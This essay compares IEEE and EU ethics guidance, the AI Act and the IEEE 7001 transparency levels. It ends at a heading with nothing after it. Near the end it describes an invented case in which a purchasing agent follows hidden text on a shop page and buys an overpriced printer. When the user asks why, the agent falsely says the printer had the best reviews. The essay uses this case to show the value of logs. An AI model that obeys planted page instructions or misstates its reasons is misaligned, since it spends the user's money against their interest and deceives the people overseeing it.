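# IEEE and EU ethics guidelines for autonomous and intelligent systems: transparency, accountability and their relation to binding law

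## The two sets of guidelines and the law around them

The engineers' association IEEE prefers the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) for what most people call artificial intelligence, meaning software and robots that make or shape decisions, from medical diagnosis programs and chatbots to driverless cars. In 2019 two groups of experts published ethical guidance for such systems. An initiative inside the IEEE produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition (EAD), a book of almost 300 pages. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), an independent group that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had set up the year before, wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the EU Guidelines). Both texts call for people to be able to find out how a system reached a decision, and for someone to answer for the result. Neither text is law, but the EU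 has since passed the AI Act, which turns some of the same demands into legal duties. Many of those duties do not apply until the end of 2027 or later.

### How the IEEE produced EAD

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had over 420,000 members in more than 160 countries in 2019. Outside the profession, people know it mainly for its technical standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, had more than 1,900 active standards at the time and also housed the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which wrote EAD. The Initiative belonged to the Industry Connections programme, which is separate from the formal standards process. EAD is therefore not an IEEE standard, although the Initiative expected parts of it to go into standards later.

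Work began in 2015. On 13 December 2016 the Initiative released version 1 of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public comment. More than a hundred experts in eight committees had contributed to it. The committee on general principles framed only four concerns at that stage: human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. Version 1 drew over 200 pages of comments. Version 2 followed in December 2017 with five new sections and drew over 300 more pages. The Initiative called the proposals in both drafts "candidate recommendations" because contributors were still weighing options. The First Edition dropped the word "candidate" after a review of each chapter's maturity and of its consistency with the other chapters and the IEEE's policy statements. For reasons of timing, it omitted the chapters on autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety of artificial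 general intelligence (future systems with abilities as broad as a human's).

By 2019 the four concerns had become eight General Principles. The authors addressed them chiefly to "creators", who design and manufacture a system, and "operators", who have expertise in using it. In short form they are:

1. **Human rights:** creators and operators respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
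2. **Well-being:** creators treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success.
3. **Data agency:** creators enable people to access their data and share it securely, so that they keep control over their identity.
4. **Effectiveness:** creators and operators provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
5. **Transparency:** the basis of a particular decision is always discoverable.
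6. **Accountability:** creators and operators ensure that a system provides an unambiguous rationale for all its decisions.
7. **Awareness of misuse:** creators guard against all potential misuses and risks of a system in operation.
8. **Competence:** creators specify the knowledge and skill that safe and effective operation requires, and operators adhere to it.

Most of the original principles use the verb "shall", which marks a requirement in engineering standards. It has no such force in EAD, because nobody checks conformity with the principles and several of them, such as guarding against "all" misuses, are too broad to check. The rest of the book covers narrower "issues", with recommendations for each, in chapters on subjects such as personal data, policy and law. The Initiative's committees also prompted much of a separate series of standards projects, which numbered fourteen by 2019.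 One of these, P7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems, was already under way when version 1 appeared.

### How the EU Guidelines came about

The European group had much less time. The Commission published a strategy for AI in April 2018 and set up the AI HLEG that June. The group's 52 members came from 28 countries and represented universities, companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and other civil society groups. Their mandate was to write ethics guidelines for people who develop, deploy or use AI professionally, and recommendations on policy and investment for the EU's institutions and member states. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission, which makes her account detailed but at times defensive.

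The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was due to produce a first draft within six months of its first meeting and a revised text three months later, a timetable that its own members criticised. The group met nine times in person. On 18 December 2018 it released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for a six-week consultation, which drew more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) dates the final text to 8 April 2019. The rules of procedure called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion. None did, though a note on the first page warns that members do not necessarily agree with every statement. Smuha argues that consensus kept any one interest group from imposing its views. It also gave each interest group some power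 to resist wording it disliked, which is relevant to the later dispute over the "red lines", or absolute limits on AI, that some members had wanted.

The consultation changed the text's basic structure. In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components: technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that combined fundamental rights, applicable regulation and moral principles. Commenters objected that this blurred law and ethics, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group appointed a small legal task force to review the document. The final version has three components, requiring trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical, and robust both technically and socially. Compliance with existing law became an explicit precondition that ethical conduct cannot replace.

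The group also cut the draft's five principles to four by dropping beneficence ("do good"), which had been among the draft's most contested points. It reduced the ten requirements to seven, partly by merging them. The group argued until the last hour of its last meeting over whether the document should include artificial general intelligence, and machines that form and act on their own moral judgments, as risks.

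The final text runs from the abstract to the practical in three chapters. The first derives four ethical principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, the principle behind the later demands for openness and explanation. The second chapter turns these into seven requirements:

1. **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and humans oversee the system.
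2. **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, reliable and resilient to attack, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. **Privacy and data governance:** those responsible protect personal data, look after the quality and integrity of data, and control access to it.
4. **Transparency:** this covers traceability, explainability, and communication with the people who deal with the system.
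5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible, and involve the people whom those systems affect.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers and users consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment, including future generations.
7. **Accountability:** this covers auditability, the reduction and reporting of harm, the handling of trade-offs, and redress.

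Requirements can conflict, for example when checking for bias needs sensitive personal data. After commenters asked for guidance on such cases, the group added a passage on trade-offs. It concluded that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form".

The third chapter is an assessment list, a set of questions that organisations can use to check their own systems against each requirement. The group had hoped to try the list on a few real cases before publication but ran out of time. Instead, organisations tested it between 26 June and 1 December 2019, and the group published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020.

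The two projects were connected. According to an endnote in EAD, the EU draft names EAD "as a major source of their inspiration". The draft's own chapter on principles shows a less direct link. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence took its five principles from AI4People, an academic project that had condensed earlier sets of principles, and a footnote lists version 2 of EAD as one of the six sets the project analysed. Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi co-wrote the AI4People paper and also sat on the executive committee of the IEEE's Initiative, with Chatila as chair. Agreement between the two texts is therefore weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it would be if unconnected groups had written them.

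### What kind of texts these are

Neither document is presented as the official position of the institution behind it. EAD carries a notice that its views are those of its authors and do not necessarily reflect the official position of the IEEE, which also disclaims liability for any use of the recommendations. The Board of Governors of the IEEE Standards Association did pass a resolution that "endorses and offers" the book to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance", but this did not make it IEEE policy.

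The European position is similar. The draft states that it is not legally binding and that nobody may regard it as an official position of the Commission. The final text adds that it creates no legal rights and imposes no legal obligations towards third parties. A Commission expert group wrote both texts, and such groups have no power to make binding rules. But on the day the final text was published, the Commission adopted a communication that welcomed the group's work and supported its ethical framework.

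Ethics guidelines such as these two are advice that anyone may choose to follow. They are easy to confuse with four other kinds of text, which differ in whom they bind and how.

A professional code binds the members of an association. Engineers accept the IEEE Code of Ethics when they join, and the IEEE can discipline or expel a member who breaks it. In June 2020 the IEEE's Board of Directors adopted a revision that grouped the code's ten commitments under three headings. The revision also added duties to protect the privacy of others and not to retaliate against people who report violations. The code commits members to improving public understanding of what new technologies, including intelligent systems, can do and what they mean for society. It governs individual engineers, not the companies that employ them. The committee on autonomous weapons that worked on version 1 of EAD wrote that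 professional codes also often fail to hold the things members build to the standards that apply to the members themselves.

A technical standard specifies requirements for a product or process in enough detail to test whether it meets them. One example is IEEE 7001, the 2021 transparency standard developed through project P7001. Companies can choose whether to follow it unless a contract or law requires them to.

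Codes of practice are closer to legislation. They describe how, in practice, an organisation can meet a duty, often one already set by law. The law firm Cobalt describes one example, the EU's code on marking AI-generated content. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act makes marking such content a legal duty. A statute like the Act binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and public authorities can penalise those who break it.

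### The AI Act in outline

In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the AI HLEG asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, was signed on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that the Act was introduced partly because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, and so cannot tell whether it treated them unfairly when they applied for a job or a public benefit. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems face the strictest duties short of a ban; they include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates creditworthiness, and safety components in products such as surgical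 robots. Limited-risk systems, such as ordinary chatbots, mainly have disclosure duties, and most other AI is classed as minimal risk, with few or no duties. Most obligations fall on the provider, who develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it in its own work. The Act also covers importers and distributors, as the law firm Cooley notes, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run.

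These rules take effect in stages. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the July 2026 amendment.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty concerning staff knowledge of AI, and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
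| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50), and enforcement of the rules that apply so far |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

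The Act originally set the last two dates at 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original date. Its preamble attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for assessing conformity. The transparency duties kept their date, except that providers whose systems for generating synthetic content were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking it. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities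 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

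## What the texts mean by transparency

Most ethical guidelines for AI include transparency, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey that found the principle in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines, more than any other. They object that each set defines it vaguely and in its own way. In the robotics principles of a British research council, for example, transparency means that a robot's users can clearly see that it is a machine. The OECD links it to people's ability to understand and challenge the outcome of a decision. EAD, the EU Guidelines and IEEE 7001 also define it differently, so a system that is transparent under one can fail under another.

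### The basis of a decision in EAD

EAD's fifth General Principle reads: "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." In a transparent system, EAD explains, it is possible to discover how and why the system made a particular decision or, in the case of a robot, acted as it did. EAD uses transparency as an umbrella term that also covers traceability, explainability and interpretability. The principle applies to every decision ("always"), but it is the only one of the eight that uses "should" instead of the stronger "shall".

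The IEEE Initiative justifies transparency mainly by the harm that opacity can cause. People who do not understand a system are more likely to be harmed when they use it, and engineers may fail to correct a fault after an accident. Because many parties often develop a system together, opacity also makes it harder to establish who was responsible. The Initiative concedes that transparency may take up a significant portion of development resources. It names five audiences, which need transparency for different reasons and to different degrees, and suggests sample mechanisms for three of them.

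| Audience | Why it needs transparency | Sample mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Users | To know what the system is doing and why | A "why-did-you-do-that button" that makes a care or domestic robot explain its last action |
| Creators, including people who validate and certify systems | To know the system's processes and input data | For certifiers, the underlying algorithms and an account of how the developers verified them |
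| Accident investigators | To investigate any accidents that occur | Secure storage of data on the sensors and the system's internal state, comparable to a flight recorder |
| People in the legal process | To inform evidence and decisions | – |
| The public | To build confidence in the technology | – |

A later chapter, on building a community's norms into machines, distinguishes four ways in which a system can be transparent: traceability, verifiability, honest design and intelligibility. Traceability here means that an inspector can follow a norm from the point where the designers identified it to the finished system, and see how the system ranks conflicting norms. Verifiability means that people can check whether the system's decisions match the norms, in some cases by mathematical proof. Even if a system cannot express every step of its reasoning in terms people understand, a log of that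 reasoning should be available for later inspection. Honest design, a term from industrial design, describes products that do not appear more capable than they are. For intelligibility, a system that reasons about ethics should explain its reasoning to a user on request.

### Traceability, explainability and communication in the EU Guidelines

The transparency requirement is based on the principle of explicability. Under this principle, an organisation should keep its processes transparent, communicate openly what a system is for and what it can do, and make decisions explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The AI HLEG reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information. The requirement has three parts and, according to the European Commission, applies to the data, the system and the business model.

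The first part is traceability, which means that developers document the decisions and the datasets and processes behind them, including how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection and research ethics, repeats the group's rationale that such records help people find out why a decision was wrong, which can prevent further mistakes. The records also make audits and explanations easier.

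Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as where to use a system. Any explanation should suit its audience, which may be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. To be transparent about its business model, an organisation should also be able to explain how far a system shapes its decisions and why it uses the system. An employer that can explain every calculation in a recruitment tool, but not why it lets the tool reject applicants, has met only part of the requirement. EAD's Principle 5 contains no such requirement.

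The remaining part, communication, means that people know they are dealing with an AI system and learn about its capabilities and limitations.

Explicability is a wider idea than explainability, and a system can satisfy it even when nobody can explain a particular output. In those cases, the EU Guidelines suggest relying instead on traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. The degree of explicability needed is "highly dependent on the context and the severity of the consequences" of a wrong output. A footnote contrasts poor shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with a system that assesses whether a convicted person should get parole.

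### Honest information in IEEE 7001

Under Principle 5, the IEEE Initiative recommended new standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", and named project P7001 as one such standard. Alan Winfield, the founding chair of the committee behind EAD's General Principles, is also the lead author of the paper that explains the draft standard.

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, meaning a person or group with an interest in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful" to the stakeholder.

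Winfield and colleagues explain that the definition mentions designers because a system is part of a larger social and technical arrangement, in which designers are responsible for providing relevant information. That information can include development records and interactive manuals as well as anything the system produces. The word "honest" excludes false or deceptive information. Stakeholders should be able to ask about the system's state at a given moment, its behaviour over a period, or the general principles by which it decides. Traceability in this scheme is transparency about past events, which investigators need after an accident.

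Explainability has a narrower meaning than in the EU Guidelines. It is the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". Explainability is therefore one kind of transparency. A technical log that only an engineer can read, for example, may make a system transparent to the engineer but not explainable.

The standard's five groups of stakeholders are users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The first two groups are non-experts and the other three are experts. The list closely follows EAD's but leaves out designers, because they are now among those who supply the information.

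The working group debated whether a bare log is enough or whether people need the information in context, for instance as an explanation. Context makes the information easier to understand, but the system then has to interpret its own behaviour, which can introduce errors or bias.

### How the definitions compare

| Question | EAD, Principle 5 | EU Guidelines | IEEE 7001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people find out? | How and why a system made a particular decision | The data and processes behind decisions, the reasons for using the system, and its capabilities and limits | Information relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour |
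| Who can find it out? | Five audiences with different needs | People who use the system or feel its effects, and others such as regulators | Five groups, each with its own requirements |
| Does the answer depend on the stakes? | No, the basis is "always" discoverable | Yes, on the context and the severity of an error | Not in the definition, but the amount of transparency needed depends on the risk |
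| Is honesty part of the definition? | No | No, deception falls under fairness | Yes |

The two texts differ most on whether the transparency required should depend on the stakes. EAD's "always" makes no exception for trivial decisions, so it applies to a film recommendation as much as to a medical diagnosis. Taken literally, it would rule out any system whose decisions nobody can account for, and EAD itself warns that some complex systems "may defy simple explanation". The EU Guidelines permit such systems if other safeguards are in place. This makes the Guidelines easier to apply to neural networks, but it also leaves the organisation to judge how serious its own mistakes would be, and an organisation that wants to avoid having to explain its decisions has a reason to judge them minor.

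EAD is less absolute in its chapter on law, where it discusses systems for courts and police forces. It says that public access to all information is "neither necessary nor feasible", and that the proper level of disclosure depends partly on what is at stake. The two passages are compatible if "discoverable" means that someone must be able to find out the basis of every decision, and "disclosure" concerns which people are entitled to see it. EAD does not draw this distinction explicitly.

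IEEE 7001 defines transparency the same way for every system, but the amount required varies and is expressed in numbered levels. Winfield and colleagues compare a car's autopilot with a music recommendation system. Certifiers need much stronger evidence about the autopilot, because a fault in it can kill people.

### Open code and false reasons

The definitions lead to different conclusions in two hard cases. In the first, a company publishes a neural network's code and weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can inspect every part of the system. Even so, nobody can predict how it will behave.

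Winfield and colleagues raise a very similar case, asking whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all of it but not understand the behaviour that emerges. They leave the question open, but their definition suggests an answer. The weights are honest information, and they are relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour because they help determine every output. But a file containing billions of numbers is not in a form meaningful to users or bystanders, so the system is not transparent to them. Safety certifiers can use the weights, together with the code and the developer's test materials, to repeat the developer's checks. Publication therefore gives them some transparency, though not an understanding of the behaviour.

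Under EAD, a system's transparency depends on what people can find out after it makes a decision. If an investigator can work out how and why the system reached a result, it meets Principle 5 even if nobody predicted that result. If the investigator can only repeat the calculation, the system fails, because the calculation shows how it reached the result but not why. EAD's chapter on law also warns against relying on the publication of algorithms or training data, because an auditor cannot tell from these alone whether a system was effective in a specific situation. Similarly, doctors need clinical trials because knowing how a company manufactures a drug does not tell them whether it works.

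The EU Guidelines also call for more than code and weights. Traceability requires records of how developers gathered and labelled the data, and communication requires an account of the system's capabilities and limits. If a company supplies these and allows audits, the system may be acceptable even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. This is most likely where errors would do little harm. Of the three texts, the EU Guidelines are the most lenient towards opaque but well-documented systems.

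The second case is a system that gives a clear, plausible and false reason. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but gives insufficient income as the reason. She understands the explanation and has no grounds to doubt it.

This is not transparency under IEEE 7001's definition, because the stated reason is false and unrelated to the cause of the decision. Whether anyone intended to deceive her doesn't matter, since the standard excludes false as well as deceptive information. Detecting the fault is harder than defining it. Winfield and colleagues describe no procedure for comparing a stated reason with the real cause, and researchers disagree about how far they can trust explanations of neural networks.

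EAD handles this case less well. The stated reason does not meet Principle 5, since it is not the basis of the decision. But the principle requires only that the basis be discoverable, and the bank's engineers may be able to find the postcode's influence in a log. The system would then be transparent in EAD's sense even though it misleads the applicant. The phrase "honest design" does not clearly rule this out, because it concerns the impression a product gives of its abilities, not the reasons it gives for a decision.

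The EU Guidelines' definition of explainability does not explicitly require an explanation to be true, though one could argue that an account which misstates the cause of a decision does not explain it. The EU Guidelines explicitly oppose deceiving people under the principle of fairness. The bank's software therefore breaches the Guidelines as a whole, but not so clearly their transparency requirement. A company that checks only whether applicants receive an explanation they can understand could miss that the explanation is false.

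### Conflicts with privacy, security and trade secrets

Transparency can expose personal data, help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the privacy problem through RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that connects to the internet, recognises faces and holds conversations. Some of the toy's explanations of its behaviour might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. They also observe that a lack of transparency is often "a first line of defence" in security.

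Their remedy is an ethical risk assessment, a study of the harms a system could cause, to guide how much transparency each group needs. They also want designers to link transparency closely to existing information security standards. A system can be open about how it protects data without exposing the data. In a medical example, a check confirms that the system encrypts patient information and shows it only to a limited list of care providers. Another of their fictional products, a hospital vacuum cleaner robot, logs its decisions for accident investigators but records no personal data. They do not discuss trade secrets, but the division into groups partly solves that problem, since a manufacturer can show source code to a certifier without publishing it.

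EAD treats these conflicts in more detail. Its chapter on embedding norms accepts that transparency to everyone is not always advisable, for example in the case of programs that protect a system from hackers. The chapter on law adds that disclosure can conflict with privacy and intellectual property, and can help people to game or attack a system. It therefore considers who needs which information, and distinguishes five categories: the procedures by which an organisation adopted a system, its data, its performance, its formal model, and explanations of its logic or outputs. If a system has sent police patrols to the wrong places, an explanation of that result may be more useful to an inquiry than the model, while an engineer who wants to improve the system may need the model.

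To help policymakers match information to audiences, the chapter includes a grid of fifteen kinds of information and four groups of people. Nearly every cell contains a question mark, which leaves the decision to others, and the IEEE Initiative does not say how to make it. The Initiative is firmer about secrecy, saying that competing interests must not, without specific justification, become a "blanket cover" for ignoring transparency or due process. It says intellectual property deserves appropriate protection, but not to the point of preventing the limited disclosure people need to judge whether a system is effective, fair and safe.

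The chapter's main practical proposal is a "public interest steward", a trusted third party with access to sensitive information that others cannot see. The steward would use this information to answer questions of public interest, but would have a duty not to reveal the specifics. The chapter also recommends that buyers and sellers specify in their contracts who can access which categories of information. In some cases, it adds, evidence that a system works or that its operators are competent may be a more efficient basis for trust than further disclosure.

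Blue CRUSH shows why openness to the public may not be enough. Police in Memphis, Tennessee, introduced this program in 2005 to predict where and when crimes were likely to occur. Its leaders held more than 200 community meetings to explain it, and EAD says the program probably would not have had the necessary public support without them. But EAD also cites research suggesting that such programs can perpetuate historical bias, which residents cannot detect at a meeting. To check for it, independent reviewers would need access to the training data, the models and tests of the system's effectiveness, some of which a police force might not want to publish.

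The EU Guidelines offer less detail. They treat transparency and privacy as equally important and cover conflicts between the two only in the general passage on trade-offs, which asks organisations to acknowledge a conflict, weigh the risks to ethical principles and document their reasoning. On trade secrets, the auditability passage accepts that information about business models and intellectual property need not always be openly available. It points to evaluations by internal and external auditors as another source of trust.

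Under this approach, the organisation that built or uses a system largely decides what to keep secret, even though it may gain the most from secrecy. In the hospital robot example used to illustrate IEEE 7001, the manufacturer likewise carries out its own risk assessment. The steward proposed in EAD would be an outsider who could check such decisions, but the proposal covers only systems used in legal matters, and EAD merely recommends that policymakers consider it.

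## The IEEE 7001 scale for measuring transparency

EAD's Principle 5 doesn't include a method for checking whether a system meets it, so the IEEE wrote its 7001 standard to provide one. An assessor checks whether the system has particular features, such as a user manual or a time-stamped log, rather than judging its transparency in general. The assessment gives five separate results, one for each group of people who need information about the system.

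### From recommendation to standard

The IEEE approved the project to write the standard on 7 December 2016 (IEEE, 2022), six days before the release of version 1 of EAD. Yet in the standard's statement of purpose, the IEEE quotes Principle 5 and describes the working group as a "direct response to a recommendation" in EAD's section on general principles. Winfield led both EAD's committee on general principles and the group that wrote the standard, which probably explains why work began before the recommendation was public.

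The IEEE approved the final text on 8 December 2021, which is why its full name is IEEE 7001-2021, and published it on 4 March 2022. It is free to download. The standard covers physical systems, such as care robots and self-driving vehicles, and software, such as chatbots and programs that recommend a medical diagnosis. Its scope includes psychological, economic and reputational harm as well as physical injury. The IEEE meant it as an "umbrella" standard, general enough to fit all of these, from which narrower standards for fields such as healthcare might develop.

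The standard sets requirements but does not specify how designers should meet them. For example, it calls for a data recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box, for accident investigators, but the draft described the recorder's functions only in very general terms.

### Five groups, each with its own scale

The working group's main difficulty was that transparency, unlike energy consumption, is not a physical quantity that an instrument can measure. Winfield and colleagues explain that the group got round this by defining testable thresholds between two extremes. At the lower extreme, an investigator can discover nothing about the causes of an accident, and at the upper, the investigator can reconstruct a detailed timeline.

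Early in the project, the working group settled on a scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for the maximum achievable. It drew up a separate scale for each of the standard's five stakeholder groups, from users to lawyers and expert witnesses. It chose five levels above zero as a compromise between making fine distinctions and keeping the differences large enough to notice. Each level is a property described in words, and the assessor decides only whether that property is "demonstrably present".

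The levels only rank transparency within each group, so level 4 does not mean twice as much transparency as level 2. Level 3 for users is unrelated to level 3 for investigators. A high level for one group does not imply a high level for another, and an average of the five groups' levels would be meaningless.

The drafters chose to push designers beyond current practice rather than write levels on which most well-designed systems of the time would score highly. Level 1 describes measures that a good system already had or could easily add. The requirements become harder from level 2 upwards, and some depended on research that was still under way. The drafters took account of advances they expected in the near and medium term, but not of artificial general intelligence or machine consciousness.

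For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers need at least a technical specification and documents showing how the manufacturer verified the system (checked that it works correctly) and validated it (checked that it suits its purpose). Higher levels may require source code and, for systems that learn, a description of what the training data contains and where it came from. The scale for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly concerns the company, not the product. It starts with certified quality management, then adds an ethical risk assessment, procedures for ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all three.

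### The levels for users and accident investigators

Winfield and colleagues published a shortened version of the user levels for robots. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes the wording for autonomous systems in general from an August 2021 draft, and reports that the published standard contains no significant changes relevant to the study.

| Level | For robots (shortened) | For all autonomous systems |
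|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in text or speech | A function that briefly and immediately explains the system's most recent activity |
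| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A function that briefly and immediately explains the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation of behaviour that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The general wording is looser at the bottom of the scale, where a web page could replace a manual, and it supplies what was missing at the top. At level 5, unlike levels 3 and 4, the user doesn't have to ask.

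The levels for accident investigators, again in the shortened version for robots, describe an increasingly informative record.

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs, with dates and times |
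| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

If a care robot knocks over a patient, investigators at level 1 can see that she stood up in front of it. At level 2, they can see from a log that the sensors detected an obstacle and the wheels kept turning. At level 3, they learn that the robot had decided to continue to the kitchen, and at level 4, that it did so because it had calculated that it had enough room to pass. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators of driverless car crashes often had to work with simple recorders whose data showed what had gone wrong but not why.

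When Winfield and colleagues wrote, level 2 was not very difficult technically, though many robots lacked the log it requires. Level 3 was harder because robots in general had no standard format. Carmakers had a closed one, and the IEEE was developing another. Level 4 requires the recorder to access processes inside the robot's control system that the robot's programming interface would not normally expose.

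The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. This makes sense because each level adds to the same body of evidence, and a recorded reason is little use if nobody knows which decision it led to or when.

User levels describe different ways of informing a person and are not cumulative. A designer may offer an interactive simulation instead of a manual, or provide both. An assessment therefore lists every level that a system meets. For example, a robot that could answer "what would you do if…?" but came without any instructions would meet level 4 and fail level 1. Anyone who saw only the highest level would overestimate what its users had been told.

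### Assessing an existing system and specifying a new one

Designers and assessors can use the scale in two ways. A System Transparency Assessment records which levels an existing system meets and the evidence for each. A System Transparency Specification sets out, before or during design, which levels a planned system should meet and why. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the assessment on RoboTED, the internet-connected teddy bear, and the specification on a hospital and care-home cleaning robot from a fictional company, nextVac.

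An earlier ethical risk assessment of RoboTED found several hazards. A child might become addicted to the toy or believe that it cared for them, and hackers might gain access to its cameras. The toy also kept no log of events, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added a data logger.

nextVac starts earlier in the process. Its staff visit hospitals and care homes to discuss cleaning needs with healthcare workers, facilities managers and contractors. They then write the transparency specification, followed by an initial product specification, and subject the latter to an ethical risk assessment under BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. If the assessment reveals problems, the company repeats the process until it has a design that is feasible, suits its customers, and deals with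 both the ethical risks and the need for transparency.

| Group | RoboTED (assessed) | nextVac (specified) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | **1 and 2:** a manual for parents that covers the risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children | **1 and 2:** a manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | **1:** the bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes | **1 and 2:** lights and sounds indicate what the robot is doing, visible cues show where its sensors are, and public information explains what data it stores |
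| Safety certifiers | **2:** certification under a toy safety standard, and descriptions of the system and its validation | **3:** certification under relevant safety standards, the same kinds of description, and a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | **2:** a data logger | **3:** a data logger that also records high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | **2:** an ethical risk assessment that they can consult | **4:** certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete audit trails |

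The specification also gives reasons for leaving levels out, as Winfield and colleagues recommend. The cleaner does not need to answer users' questions because it has only a few behaviours, which it indicates with lights and sounds. It does not need to log the reasons for its actions because its behaviours are limited and it does not learn. A regulator or hospital could challenge these arguments more easily than if the company had left the higher levels blank.

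The examples also raise a privacy problem that Winfield and colleagues do not discuss. The investigators' levels are cumulative, so both robots must meet level 1 and record the situation around them. In a child's bedroom or on a hospital ward, such a recording could easily include personal data. The nextVac specification states that the logger will record no personal data, but does not explain how the robot could record its surroundings without also recording the patients in them.

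### An illustration: an agent that sends email and makes purchases

Winfield and colleagues used robots for both of their examples. The same method can be applied to AI agents with access to a person's email account and payment card, which have since become common. The scores below illustrate this for an invented product and do not come from a published assessment. In these scores, the web pages and messages that the agent reads count as its surroundings, because the published levels for investigators refer to robots.

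| Group | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 3 and 4 | Help pages describe how the agent behaves, and it answers questions about its last action and about hypothetical situations. It has no interactive training material. |
| Public and bystanders | 0 | Emails go out under the user's name, with no sign that software wrote them. |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | The company gives certifiers a description of the system and of how it validated it, but no simulation or source code. |
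| Accident investigators | 2 | The company stores copies of the pages the agent saw and a time-stamped log of instructions and actions, in its own format. |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1 | The company has certified quality management but has not carried out an ethical risk assessment. |

Suppose the log also contains the agent's reasoning, written in plain English before each purchase. This would not raise the score, because level 3 requires a standard format and the levels are cumulative. If the company switched to an open format, the score would rise from 2 to 4, even if nobody had checked whether the written reasoning reflects what led to the purchases.

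Suppose the agent buys an overpriced printer because the shop's web page contains hidden text that instructs AI agents to choose it. When the user asks why, the agent replies that the printer had the best reviews. The agent still meets level 3 for users, since it has a function that explains its last action. But the level 2 record is better evidence here than the level 3 explanation, because an investigator with the log and the stored pages could find the hidden text and see that the agent read it just before it paid.

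The scale is less useful if the shop also uses an agent. The IEEE excluded transparency between systems from the standard's scope, so no level covers what the two agents must disclose to each other while they negotiate a price.

### Objections and the authors' replies

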